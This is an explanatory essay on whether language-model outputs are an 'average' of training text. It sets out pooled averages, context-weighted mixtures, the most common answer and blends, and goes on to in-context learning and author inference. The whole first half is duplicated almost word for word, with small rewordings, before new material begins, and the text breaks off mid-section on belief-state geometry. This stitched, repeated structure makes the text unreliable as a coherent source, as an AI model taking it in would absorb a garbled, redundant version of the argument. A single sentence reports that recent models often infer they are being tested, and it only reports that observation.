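# How language models represent context, persona and source reliability

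## What language models are trained to do and what "averaging" could mean

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every *token* that could come next. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers train the model on *next-token prediction*. They run it over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model, released in July 2026, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video (Willison, 2026).

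A *base model* has had only this training, so it continues documents. Given half a recipe, it produces the other half. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Post-training* turns a base model into an assistant. It usually consists of more prediction training, now on instructions paired with helpful responses, followed by training against a reward that reflects human preferences (Wagner and Abend, 2025, *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*). The *context* is everything the model conditions on when it predicts, meaning the prompt, the conversation so far and what they imply about the situation.

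The statistician Cosma Shalizi describes how a language model processes text in his notes *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023). The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At each position, an operation called *attention* then computes a weighted average of the vectors up to that point, with more weight on the closest matches. A small neural network transforms the result, and the model repeats both steps many times. The intermediate vectors are the model's *activations*. Researchers study them with a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to read a property such as truth from the activations, or by *steering*, which means changing the activations directly to see how the output changes.

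The model finally outputs a score z for each token, and the program picks a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T). This random choice is called *sampling*, and T is the *temperature*. At T = 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities. As T falls towards zero, the probability of picking the top-scoring token approaches 1, while a high T makes the probabilities more equal.

### Why people call the output an average

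The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known statement of the averaging view in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). He asks the reader to imagine storing all the text on the web in one per cent of the space it needs. An exact copy won't fit, so the storage program keeps statistical regularities and reconstructs the rest on demand. Part of reconstruction is interpolation, as when an image program restores a lost pixel by averaging the pixels around it. Chiang holds that ChatGPT does the same with prose when a user asks it to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. On this view, the facts ChatGPT invents are compression artefacts, even when they are well written.

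A later essay, *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (Chiang, 2024), applies the idea of averaging to fiction. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt for a ten-thousand-word story leaves nearly all the choices to the program. Chiang says the program can make them by taking an average of the choices other writers have made, which he equates with the least interesting choices possible. He says it can also imitate a specific writer, so he does not present averaging as the only way a program fills in those choices.

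Some evidence supports the complaint about blandness. Chayka (2025), in *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts*, calls AI "a technology of averages" and reports an MIT experiment in which more than fifty students wrote essays unaided, with Google Search or with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT essays converged on the same words and ideas. When asked whether the fortunate have a greater duty to help others, all the ChatGPT users argued that they do, while the other groups included some critics of philanthropy. In a Cornell study, Indian and American participants who used AI suggestions wrote more alike than those who wrote alone, and their most common favourite food was pizza. Each study had fewer than a hundred participants.

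Still Water's *Why your AI outputs feel "average"*, a blog post written in Chiang's defence, goes further and argues that the model itself computes averages. On this account, training represents words as points in a mathematical space, with words that have related uses close together. A question about the capital of Japan in the Heian period falls near the weighted midpoint of "Japan", "capital" and "Heian", and the nearest word is Kyoto. The post argues that a weighted sum of vectors is equivalent to an average, and that the model is therefore an averaging machine.

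The post is right that language models compute averages. Shalizi makes the same observation about attention, which he identifies with a smoothing method that two statisticians published independently in 1964. But attention averages the vectors for the tokens in the prompt, not the answers that different authors gave in the training text. Still Water grants that neural networks use other mathematics, but assigns it mainly to training. Yet a running model also uses a small network after each attention step, which processes every token the model reads or writes and does not average. Kyoto is the correct answer, not a compromise between sources. Averaging vectors doesn't determine whether a model tracks the whole corpus, one kind of source or the majority.

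The text used to train models has also changed since 2023. Chiang wrote that his comparison would stop applying once models produced text as good as their input, good enough to train new models on. A year later, Pike (2024), in *LLMs Aren't Just "Trained On the Internet" Anymore*, pointed to Microsoft's small phi-3-mini model, whose developers credited part of its performance to high-quality text generated by larger models. Pike also cited reports that AI companies were paying the data firm Scale more than a billion dollars a year, some of it for new material by lawyers, poets and academics. An average over text that developers deliberately assemble need not resemble the average web page.

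### Four claims that share a word

Calling a model's answer an average of its training text could mean that the model gives each answer as often as it occurs in all of that text, whatever the source or setting. We call this the *pooled average*. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), a thesis on information theory and learning, gives the example of computing a single distribution of words for an entire library, a separate one for the fiction alone, or one for each title. The pooled average corresponds to the single distribution for the library.

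The *context-weighted mixture* keeps the separate distributions and weights each by how probable that kind of text is given the preceding text. Halfway through a novel, the distribution for fiction gets nearly all the weight.

The *most common answer* is what statisticians call the mode. A model that always gives it discards every minority answer, however large the minority.

A *blend* lies between the answers and may match none of them. If half the sources give 10,000 as the number of dead in a battle and half give 20,000, a blend is 15,000. A pooled average would give each figure half the time and would never give 15,000.

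Chiang's first essay switches between these meanings of averaging without saying so. It opens with a Xerox photocopier that scanned a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres and labelled all three 14.13. The copier had stored one label and reused it for the others, whereas blending the labels would have given 17.55. This is much closer to what a model does when it always gives the most common answer. The averaged pixels a few pages later are a true blend. The passage about the sock, written in the style of the Declaration of Independence, is harder to classify. Chiang presents it as a point between two texts, but it keeps both the Declaration's syntax and the laundry intact, and a model that took its style from one cue in the prompt and its subject from another would produce the same thing.

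The MIT result has a similar problem. Nataliya Kosmyna, who co-wrote the study, summed it up to Chayka as "Average everything everywhere all at once". But a pooled average of writing about philanthropy would include critics of philanthropy at the rate they occur in the corpus. In the ChatGPT essays, one answer displaced the others, and no critics appeared. This is evidence against the pooled average, at least on this question, though it comes from a post-trained assistant and the students who relied on it.

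*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) uses "average" in yet another sense. It borrows the JPEG comparison and describes models as built to reproduce the probabilities of text faithfully "on average". Here the phrase refers to error. Such a model does best in situations that are common in its training data and worst in rare ones. This worry is reasonable and compatible with any of the four claims about what the answer itself will be.

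### The mixture formula

Write x for the context, y for a possible answer and z for the kind of text, such as a forum thread or an encyclopedia page. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The term p(z|x) is the probability that the text is of kind z, given everything so far, and p(y|x,z) is how often answer y follows in text of that kind. Multiplying the two for each kind and adding the results gives p(y|x). This formula holds for any distribution. The important term is p(z|x), because replacing it with each kind's overall share of the corpus, which ignores the context, gives the pooled average.

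An example with invented figures shows how much that term matters. Take the popular myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. Suppose forum pages make up 90% of the text about it, and 70% of them repeat the myth. Encyclopedia pages make up the other 10%, and 5% of them repeat it. The pooled average for the myth is then 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 63.5%.

If the corpus stays the same but the context looks like an encyclopedia, with a dry opening sentence and a Latin species name, the model might put 96% on that kind of page and 4% on a forum. The probability of the myth is then 0.96 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.70 = 7.6%. A model that always picks the most common answer in that corpus gives the myth 100%, because the myth makes up 63.5% of the pooled answers.

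A short opening can raise the probability that a text is an encyclopedia page from 10% to 96%. The odds start at 1 to 9 and must reach 24 to 1, so the opening has to be 216 times as likely on an encyclopedia page as on a forum. Eight tokens would be enough if each were independently twice as likely on an encyclopedia page, because eight doublings make 256.

### Why prediction training rewards the mixture

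At each position, training penalizes the model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty is usually called *cross-entropy* or log loss. Of the pages in the corpus that begin in the encyclopedic way just described, 7.6% by assumption go on to repeat the myth. On these pages, a model that predicts the pooled 63.5% has an average penalty of 0.97 (using natural logarithms), while a model that predicts 7.6% has an average penalty of 0.27. Overconfidence about the source also raises the penalty slightly, to about 0.275 for a model that treats the page as certainly from an encyclopedia and predicts 5%. A model that gave the myth 100% would incur an infinite penalty on the first page that denied it, so this objective cannot produce a habit of always giving the most common answer. That habit has to come from low-temperature sampling, post-training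 or something in the context.

*LLM Biases* (2026) generalises this arithmetic with a lemma for the simplest case, where the same contexts recur in the data. The lemma shows that the predictor with the lowest cross-entropy gives each continuation a probability exactly equal to its frequency in that context, regardless of its frequency across all contexts. Wagner and Abend state the same ideal for language models in general.

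*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) studies a toy setting in which each document has one of D hidden topics. Each topic is only a list of word frequencies, and the model must predict the next word without being told the topic. The best possible predictor uses the words so far to calculate how probable each topic is, then averages the topics' word frequencies, weighted by those probabilities. The paper proves that the weight on a wrong topic shrinks exponentially as the document gets longer.

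That describes the best predictor, and a trained network may do worse. Real contexts rarely repeat word for word, so, as Shalizi points out, a model must draw on similar ones, which makes its estimates slightly biased but much less noisy. Some pooling is therefore unavoidable, and this is probably the soundest part of the averaging view. We would expect more pooling when the context is unusual or gives little information about its source.

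Cagnetta and Christensen also trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and found that they did not always learn the mixture. A network trained on 32 topics matched the ideal mixture on documents from those topics, but on a document with a new topic it did worse than it would have by giving every word equal odds. With 8,192 topics, the network used a simpler strategy of counting the words already in the document and predicting more of the same. To learn the mixture, a network needs many more training tokens than the number of topics multiplied by the number of words in the vocabulary. Both strategies depend on the context, and neither is the pooled average.

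Evidence that full-sized models fit the mixture picture is less direct. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) assumes that each document has hidden properties, drawn at random, which modify the grammar that generates its sentences. The resulting curve fits published measurements of how many bits per character several large models need to encode web text. The good fit makes the assumption reasonable, but showing that the models carry an estimate of the hidden properties would require tests on their internals.

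### Estimating a distribution and answering a question

In the goldfish example so far, the model's goal has been to match how often each answer occurs. People who ask a chatbot a question mostly want one good answer instead. Wagner and Abend call the first goal *distribution estimation* and the second *response prediction*, and they argue that researchers often mix up the two.

Their example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model completing the sentence "The coin landed on" will reflect how people write about coins. Heads comes up more often in writing than it should, so the model's probability for heads may be well above 60%. A model asked for the probability of heads should answer 60%, and one asked to guess the next toss should always guess heads. Always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads on only 60% of tosses, to match the coin, is right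 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The three requests therefore have different correct answers, and always guessing heads doesn't mean that the model has lost track of the coin's bias.

Wagner and Abend use an American survey in which, in their rounded figures, 80% of respondents believed the Earth is round, 10% believed it is flat and 10% were unsure. A model that reproduced these proportions would argue for a flat Earth in a tenth of its conversations, possibly with complete confidence. Hardly anyone wants this from an assistant, but a novelist may want it from a tool that writes dialogue for a crowd of characters.

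The form of the prompt can shift a model from one task to the other, even without post-training. People who answer questions usually give their best guess rather than choosing at random among possible answers in proportion to how likely they think each one is. Text in question-and-answer form is therefore more concentrated than text in general, and so is the output of a base model that imitates it accurately. Wagner and Abend conclude that some of what researchers call mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's answers, may accurately reflect the data. I would not extend that conclusion to all mode collapse.

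## What language models are trained to do and what "averaging" could mean

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every *token* that could come next. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. To train the model, developers run it over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjust the network's internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a slightly higher probability. This is called *next-token prediction*. Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model, released in July 2026, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video (Willison, 2026).

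A *base model* has had only this training, so it continues documents. Given half a recipe, it produces the other half. It may well follow a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Post-training* turns a base model into an assistant. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes its two usual parts. The model first gets more prediction training, on instructions with helpful responses, and is then trained against a reward that reflects human preferences. The *context* is everything the model conditions on when it predicts, meaning the prompt, the conversation so far and what they imply about the situation.

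The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023) describes how a language model works in his notes, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. An operation called *attention* then computes, at each position, a weighted average of the vectors up to that point, with more weight on the closest matches. A small neural network transforms the result, and the model repeats both steps many times. The intermediate vectors are the model's *activations*. Researchers study them with a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to read a property such as truth from the activations, or by *steering*, changing the activations to see how the output changes.

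The model finally produces a score z for each token, and the program picks a token at random with probability proportional to exp(z/T). This step is called *sampling*, and T is the *temperature*. At T = 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities. As T falls towards zero, it picks the top-scoring token almost every time, while a high T makes the probabilities more equal.

### Why people call the output an average

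The best-known statement of the averaging view is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023). Chiang asks the reader to imagine compressing all the text on the web to one per cent of its size. An exact copy won't fit, so the program stores statistical regularities and reconstructs the rest on demand. It does this partly by interpolation, as when an image program restores a lost pixel by averaging the pixels around it. Chiang holds that ChatGPT does the same with prose when a user asks it to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. On this view, invented facts are compression artefacts written in fluent prose.

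A later essay, *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (Chiang, 2024), applies the idea to fiction. A hundred-word prompt for a ten-thousand-word story leaves nearly all the choices to the program. Chiang says the program can make them by averaging the choices other writers have made, which he equates with making the least interesting choices possible. He says it can also imitate a specific writer, so even this prominent advocate of the averaging view does not present it as a complete explanation.

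Some evidence supports the complaint about blandness. In *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts*, Chayka (2025) calls AI "a technology of averages" and reports an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which more than fifty students wrote essays unaided, with Google Search or with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT essays converged on the same words and ideas. When asked whether the fortunate have a greater duty to help others, all the students using ChatGPT argued that they do, while some in the other groups criticised philanthropy. In a Cornell study, Indian and American participants who used AI suggestions wrote more alike than those who wrote alone, and most often named pizza as their favourite food. Each study had fewer than a hundred participants.

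Still Water's *Why your AI outputs feel "average"*, a blog post defending Chiang, goes further by claiming that the model itself computes by averaging. On this account, training arranges words as points in a mathematical space, with words that have related uses close together. A question about the capital of Japan in the Heian period lands near the weighted midpoint of "Japan", "capital" and "Heian", where the nearest word is Kyoto. The post argues that a weighted sum of vectors is equivalent to an average, and that the model is therefore an averaging machine.

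Language models do compute averages, in the step called attention. Shalizi makes the same observation and identifies attention with a smoothing method that two statisticians published independently in 1964. But attention averages the vectors for the tokens in the prompt, not the answers that different authors gave in the training text. Still Water grants that neural networks also use other mathematics, but assigns it mainly to training. However, the small network after each attention step does something other than averaging, and it operates on every token the model reads or writes. The answer "Kyoto" is also correct, rather than a compromise between sources. A model could average vectors at every layer and still track the whole corpus, one kind of source or the majority, so the averaging does not determine which of these it tracks.

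What counts as "the training text" has also changed since 2023. Chiang wrote that his comparison would stop applying once models produced text as good as their input, good enough to train new models on. A year later Pike (2024), in *LLMs Aren't Just "Trained On the Internet" Anymore*, pointed to Microsoft's small phi-3-mini model, whose developers credited part of its performance to high-quality text generated by larger models. Pike also cited reports that AI companies were paying the data firm Scale more than a billion dollars a year, some of it for new material by lawyers, poets and academics. An average over text that developers have put together deliberately need not resemble the average web page.

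### Four claims that share a word

Calling a model's answer an average of its training text could mean that it is a *pooled average*, where the model gives each answer as often as it occurs in all of that text, whatever the source or setting. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), a thesis on information theory and learning, describes computing a single distribution of words for an entire library, a separate one for the fiction alone, or one for each title. The pooled average corresponds to the distribution for the entire library.

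The *context-weighted mixture* keeps a separate distribution for each kind of text and weights each one by how probable that kind is, given the text so far. Halfway through a novel, nearly all the weight goes to the distribution for fiction rather than the one for cookery books.

The *most common answer* is what statisticians call the mode. A model that always gives it discards every minority answer, however large the minority.

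A *blend* lies between the sources' answers and may match none of them. If half the sources give a battle's death toll as 10,000 and half give it as 20,000, a blend is 15,000. A pooled average would produce 10,000 half the time and 20,000 the other half, but never 15,000.

Chiang's first essay switches between these meanings of "averaging" without marking the change. It opens with a Xerox photocopier that scanned a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres and labelled all three 14.13. The copier had stored one label and reused it for the others, so one answer displaced the rest, much as in a model that always gives the most common answer. Blending the labels would have produced 17.55. The averaged pixels later in the essay are a true blend. The passage about a lost sock in the style of the Declaration of Independence is harder to classify. Chiang presents it as a point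 between two texts, but it keeps both the Declaration's syntax and the laundry subject matter intact. A model that took its style from one cue in the prompt and its subject from another would produce the same thing.

The MIT result has a similar problem. Nataliya Kosmyna, who co-wrote the study, described it to Chayka as "Average everything everywhere all at once". But a pooled average of writing about philanthropy would include critics of philanthropy as often as they appear in the corpus, and the ChatGPT essays included none. This is evidence against the pooled average, at least on this question, although it comes from a post-trained assistant and the students who relied on it.

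*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in another sense. It borrows the JPEG comparison and says that large models are meant to reproduce the probabilities of text faithfully "on average". Here the phrase describes a model's error, which is lowest in situations that are common in its training data and highest in rare ones. This is a reasonable worry, and it is compatible with any of the four claims about what the model's answer will be.

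### The mixture formula

Write x for the context, y for a possible answer and z for the kind of text, such as a forum thread or an encyclopedia page. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The term p(z|x) is the probability that the text is of kind z, given everything so far. The term p(y|x,z) is how often answer y follows in text of that kind. Multiplying the two for each kind and adding the products gives p(y|x), the probability of answer y given the context. The formula holds for any distribution, but the result depends on how the two terms use the context x. If both ignored x, each kind would be weighted by its overall share of the corpus, and the formula would give the pooled average.

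An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose forum pages make up 90% of the text on goldfish memory, and 70% of them repeat the popular myth that it lasts three seconds. Encyclopedia pages make up the other 10%, and 5% of them repeat the myth. The pooled average for the myth is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 63.5%.

If the context looks like an encyclopedia, with a dry opening sentence and a Latin species name, the model might assign a 96% probability to that kind of page and 4% to a forum. It would then give the myth a probability of 0.96 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.70 = 7.6%. A model trained on the same corpus that always picks the most common pooled answer would give the myth 100%, because the myth makes up 63.5% of the pooled answers.

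A short opening can raise the probability of an encyclopedia page from 10% to 96%. The odds start at 1 to 9 and must reach 24 to 1, so the opening has to be 216 times as likely on an encyclopedia page as on a forum. Eight tokens would be enough if each were independently twice as likely on an encyclopedia page, because eight doublings make 256.

### Why prediction training rewards the mixture

At each position, training penalizes the model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty is called *cross-entropy* or log loss. Of the pages in the corpus that begin in this encyclopedic way, 7.6% go on to repeat the myth. On those encyclopedic pages, a model that predicts the pooled 63.5% has an average penalty of 0.97 (using natural logarithms), while a model that predicts 7.6% has an average penalty of 0.27. Overcorrecting would also raise the penalty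 slightly, to about 0.275 for a model that treated the page as certainly an encyclopedia and predicted 5%. A model that gave the myth 100% would incur an infinite penalty on the first page that denied it. So this objective does not train a model to give only the most common answer when the text varies. That behavior has to come from low-temperature sampling, from post-training or from a context in which one answer does dominate.

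For the simplest case, where the same contexts recur in the data, *LLM Biases* (2026) proves that the predictor with the lowest cross-entropy gives, in each context, exactly the frequencies of what followed that context, not the frequencies pooled across contexts.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, prove the result for the mixture itself in a toy setting. Each document has one of D hidden topics, defined only by their word frequencies, and the model must predict the next word. The best possible predictor computes the probability of each topic from the words so far, then averages the topics' word frequencies, weighted by those probabilities. The weight on a wrong topic shrinks exponentially as the document gets longer.

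That describes the best predictor, and a trained network may predict less well. Real contexts hardly ever repeat word for word, so, as Shalizi points out, a model must use data from similar contexts, which makes its estimates more biased but less noisy. Some pooling is therefore unavoidable, and one would expect more of it where the context is unusual or contains little evidence about its source. This is probably the soundest part of the averaging view.

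Cagnetta and Christensen also trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and these did not always learn the mixture. With 32 topics, a network matched the ideal mixture on documents from those topics, but on documents with a new topic it did worse than assigning every word equal probability. With 8,192 topics, the network used a simpler strategy, predicting more of the same words based on their counts in the document so far. Learning the mixture takes many more training tokens than the number of topics multiplied by the vocabulary size. Both strategies still depend on the context, and neither is the pooled average.

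The evidence for full-sized models is weaker. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) assumes that each document has hidden properties, drawn at random, that modify the grammar generating its sentences. It fits the curve this assumption predicts to published measurements of how many bits per character several large models need to encode web text. The fit makes the assumption reasonable, but showing that the models carry an estimate of the hidden properties would require tests on their activations.

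### Estimating a distribution and answering a question

The goldfish example has so far treated the model's job as matching how often each answer occurs, but people who ask a chatbot a question mostly want one good answer. Wagner and Abend call the first goal *distribution estimation* and the second *response prediction*, and they argue that researchers often confuse the two.

Their example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model completing the sentence "The coin landed on" will reflect how people write about coins, and because they write "heads" more often than "tails", it may give heads a probability well above 60%. If asked for the probability of heads, the model should answer 60%, but if asked to guess the next toss, it should always answer heads. Always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads only 60% of the time is right 52% of the time (0.6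 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always answering heads is therefore not a sign that the model has lost track of the coin's bias.

The distinction matters more for factual questions. Wagner and Abend give the example of an American survey in which roughly 80% of respondents said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat and 10% were unsure. A model that reproduced that spread would argue for a flat Earth in about a tenth of its conversations, possibly with complete confidence. Hardly anyone wants this from an assistant, although a novelist might want it from a tool that writes dialogue for a crowd.

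The form of the prompt can shift a model from one task to the other, even without post-training. People who answer questions usually give their best guess rather than picking at random in proportion to how likely they think each answer is. A base model that imitates question-and-answer text faithfully will tend to concentrate its answers too. Wagner and Abend conclude that some of what researchers call mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's answers, may accurately reflect the data.

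Post-training also affects calibration, though. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model was well calibrated, meaning that answers to which it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Afterwards, it was less well calibrated on the same kind of question.

### What each claim predicts

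The four claims make different predictions about the goldfish question. The forum column below assumes that the model assigns a 96% probability to the text being from a forum page and 4% to it being from an encyclopedia.

| Claim | Myth on an encyclopedia page | Myth on a forum page | Many answers drawn in one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 63.5% | 63.5% | The spread of the whole corpus |
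| Context-weighted mixture | 7.6% | 67.4% | The spread for that setting |
| Most common pooled answer | 100% | 100% | The same answer each time |
| Blend | No fixed figure | No fixed figure | A compromise, such as "partly true" |

A forum page is a poor test because the pooled average and the mixture differ by only four points there, compared with 56 on an encyclopedia page.

If the pooled average is right, only a change in the corpus can change the answer, whatever the framing. Doubling the number of encyclopedia pages would lower the myth's probability from 63.5% to about 58% in every context, including forums. Under the context-weighted mixture, the same change would lower the probability in an encyclopedia context from 7.6% to about 6.3%, a small effect compared with that of framing. The mixture should also produce a wide spread of answers when the context doesn't indicate the kind of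 page.

A model that always gives the most common answer in the pooled corpus would not respond to either change. It would give the myth 100% of the time until the myth fell below half of the corpus, and then never give it. In a context-sensitive version of this claim, the model gives the most common answer *for the setting*, so it would always give the myth on the forum and never on the encyclopedia page. Repeated identical answers in one setting are consistent with both versions, so distinguishing them also requires changing the setting.

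If a model blended its sources, it would give answers that no source contains. This would be easiest to detect with numerical questions on which sources cluster around two values, because a blended answer would fall in the gap between them. Verbal answers are easier to mistake for blends. Wagner and Abend imagine a response which reports that most people believe the Earth is round, that the scientific evidence supports them and that a minority believes it is flat. This response mentions both views without averaging them, and an encyclopedia page on the subject might well contain it.

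## How the preceding text changes what a model predicts

The mixture formula gives a good prediction only if the model has a good estimate of p(z|x), the probability that the text is of a given kind. Most documents in a training corpus are not labeled by kind, so a base model has to infer it from the wording, spelling and layout. For example, a Latin species name makes it more likely that the text comes from an encyclopedia, and "lol" makes it less likely.

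The same cues carry information about the author. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagines a text that opens by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes they are, but to continue the text plausibly, a model must predict what else such a person would believe. By the same reasoning, a careless claim early in a text makes another more likely later. Models can also infer the purpose of a conversation. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models often infer that they are being tested.

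### Adding up the cues

Bayes' rule updates the starting odds by multiplying them by how many times more likely each cue is on an encyclopedia page than on a forum page. In the goldfish example, the odds of an encyclopedia page start at 1 to 9. Suppose the opening contains a Latin name, a dry definition and a length in millimetres, each six times more likely on an encyclopedia page.

| Cues so far | Odds of an encyclopedia page | As a probability | Probability of the myth |
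|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% | 63.5% |
| One | 6 to 9 | 40% | 44% |
| Two | 36 to 9 | 80% | 18% |
| Three | 216 to 9, or 24 to 1 | 96% | 7.6% |

Multiplying by six each time is correct only if the cues are independent, meaning that within each kind of page, one cue doesn't make the next any more or less likely. Real cues often occur together. A forum user who pastes a paragraph from a care guide copies its Latin name, dry tone and millimetres. If the three cues always occur together, the second and third add no information, and the odds should stay at 6 to 9. A model that multiplied anyway would give an encyclopedia a probability of 96% instead of the correct 40%, and the myth 7.6% instead of 44%. On such pages, its average log loss would be 1.18 instead of 0.69.

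The correct method is to multiply by how much more likely each cue is *given the cues before it*. If the definition is only twice as likely once the Latin name has appeared, and the millimetres only 1.5 times as likely after both, the total factor is 6 × 2 × 1.5 = 18. The odds are then 2 to 1, and the probability of the myth is about 27%. Prediction training penalizes double counting, but it can correct it only for combinations of cues that appear often enough in the corpus. A model will probably be overconfident about the source when familiar cues appear in an unfamiliar combination.

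### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could learn a task from a few examples. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it rated "Polish" the most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was". Researchers call this *in-context learning*, because the examples change the output without changing the network's internal numbers. Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that it is the same kind of inference as guessing the type of document.

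In their theory, each training document has a hidden *concept* that governs how its text unfolds. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept, and it can then do the same with a prompt:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

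This is the mixture formula with an integral in place of the sum. After n examples, the evidence multiplies the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r is negative, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. With r = −ln 6 and n = 3, the factor is 1/216, as in the goldfish example.

A list of examples, however, differs from ordinary text. In a real biography, "German" is followed by an occupation, not by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the most likely answer still becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided that the evidence within each example outweighs the misleading evidence at the transitions between examples. Longer examples help because they contain more of the useful evidence. The proof assumes that the model matches its training distribution exactly and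 that the right concept is among those in the training data.

They also trained small networks on an artificial language with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, when its word transitions were random, and when the prompt used a concept absent from training. So in this setting, the network used the examples to select something it had already learned. LSTMs, an older type of network, did better than transformers, so in-context learning did not depend on attention.

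Xie and colleagues also found that putting the same four examples in a different order changed accuracy by 10–40%. The order would make no difference to an exact Bayesian who treats the examples as interchangeable. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes a related 2024 test by Falck and colleagues. If a model gives heads a 60% chance on the next toss, its predictions for later tosses should also average 60% over all the tosses it might generate in between. The predictions of GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B drifted instead, especially on long sequences.

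Order effects do not refute the Bayesian account outright. Order carries information in ordinary text, so even a perfect predictor of such text would react somewhat to the order of a list. How much of the 10–40% this explains is unclear. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, treat the rest as measurable excess log loss. They split the expected excess loss of a single ordering into the excess loss of a predictor that averages over all orderings and the amount by which averaging reduces the loss. A model can therefore be close to Bayesian on average and still deviate for any particular ordering. They trace the effect to the positional encoding, which represents each token's position in the text.

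Coin tosses give a cleaner test of how models update. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly follow Bayes' rule as tosses accumulate in the prompt, and that their errors come mainly from the biased expectations they often start with. Under Bayes' rule, a model that starts as if it had already seen eight heads in ten tosses, and then reads 90 tosses with 45 heads, should predict a 53% chance of heads. The tosses also affected predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did. Together with the drift that Falck and colleagues measured, these results support using the Bayesian account to predict the direction and rough size of an update, but give little reason to trust it for exact probabilities.

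### Inferring an author

Andreas claims that language models, while predicting text, sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs and goals of whoever produced it. In his account, these representations then influence what the model writes, much as an author's beliefs influence what the author writes.

Andreas illustrates both with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A. Another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. He trained an LSTM on 10,000 articles that were not labeled by author.

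Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with an A author and 33% with a B author. A model that drew each proposition from the pooled average would almost never produce such consistent articles. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, ten independent draws all come from A about 0.1% of the time.

A probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy. If each token is one proposition, that is about the best any reader could do, because the only unavoidable mistakes are on the roughly 2% of articles whose authors believe both sets but draw their first five propositions from just one. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, 89% of its output was of the A type, so the representation affected the text.

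Product reviews naturally have the same structure, because reviewers contradict one another but each review is mostly coherent. Andreas cites an experiment by Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network generate favourable or hostile reviews.

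Andreas limits his claims to narrow, task-specific representations, and notes that 2022 models still contradicted themselves within a paragraph. His account also doesn't require the network to have beliefs of its own. The encyclopedia network as a whole had no consistent view on any proposition, because its articles contradicted one another. Post-training complicates this by giving a chatbot a default character, the Assistant persona.

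### Beliefs as positions in the network

In Andreas's encyclopedia the author stays the same for the whole article, but hidden properties of real text change along the way, so a good predictor has to keep revising its estimate. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether small transformers do this. They generated training text with *hidden Markov models*, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can keep a running probability for each hidden state, and this list of probabilities is called the *belief state*.

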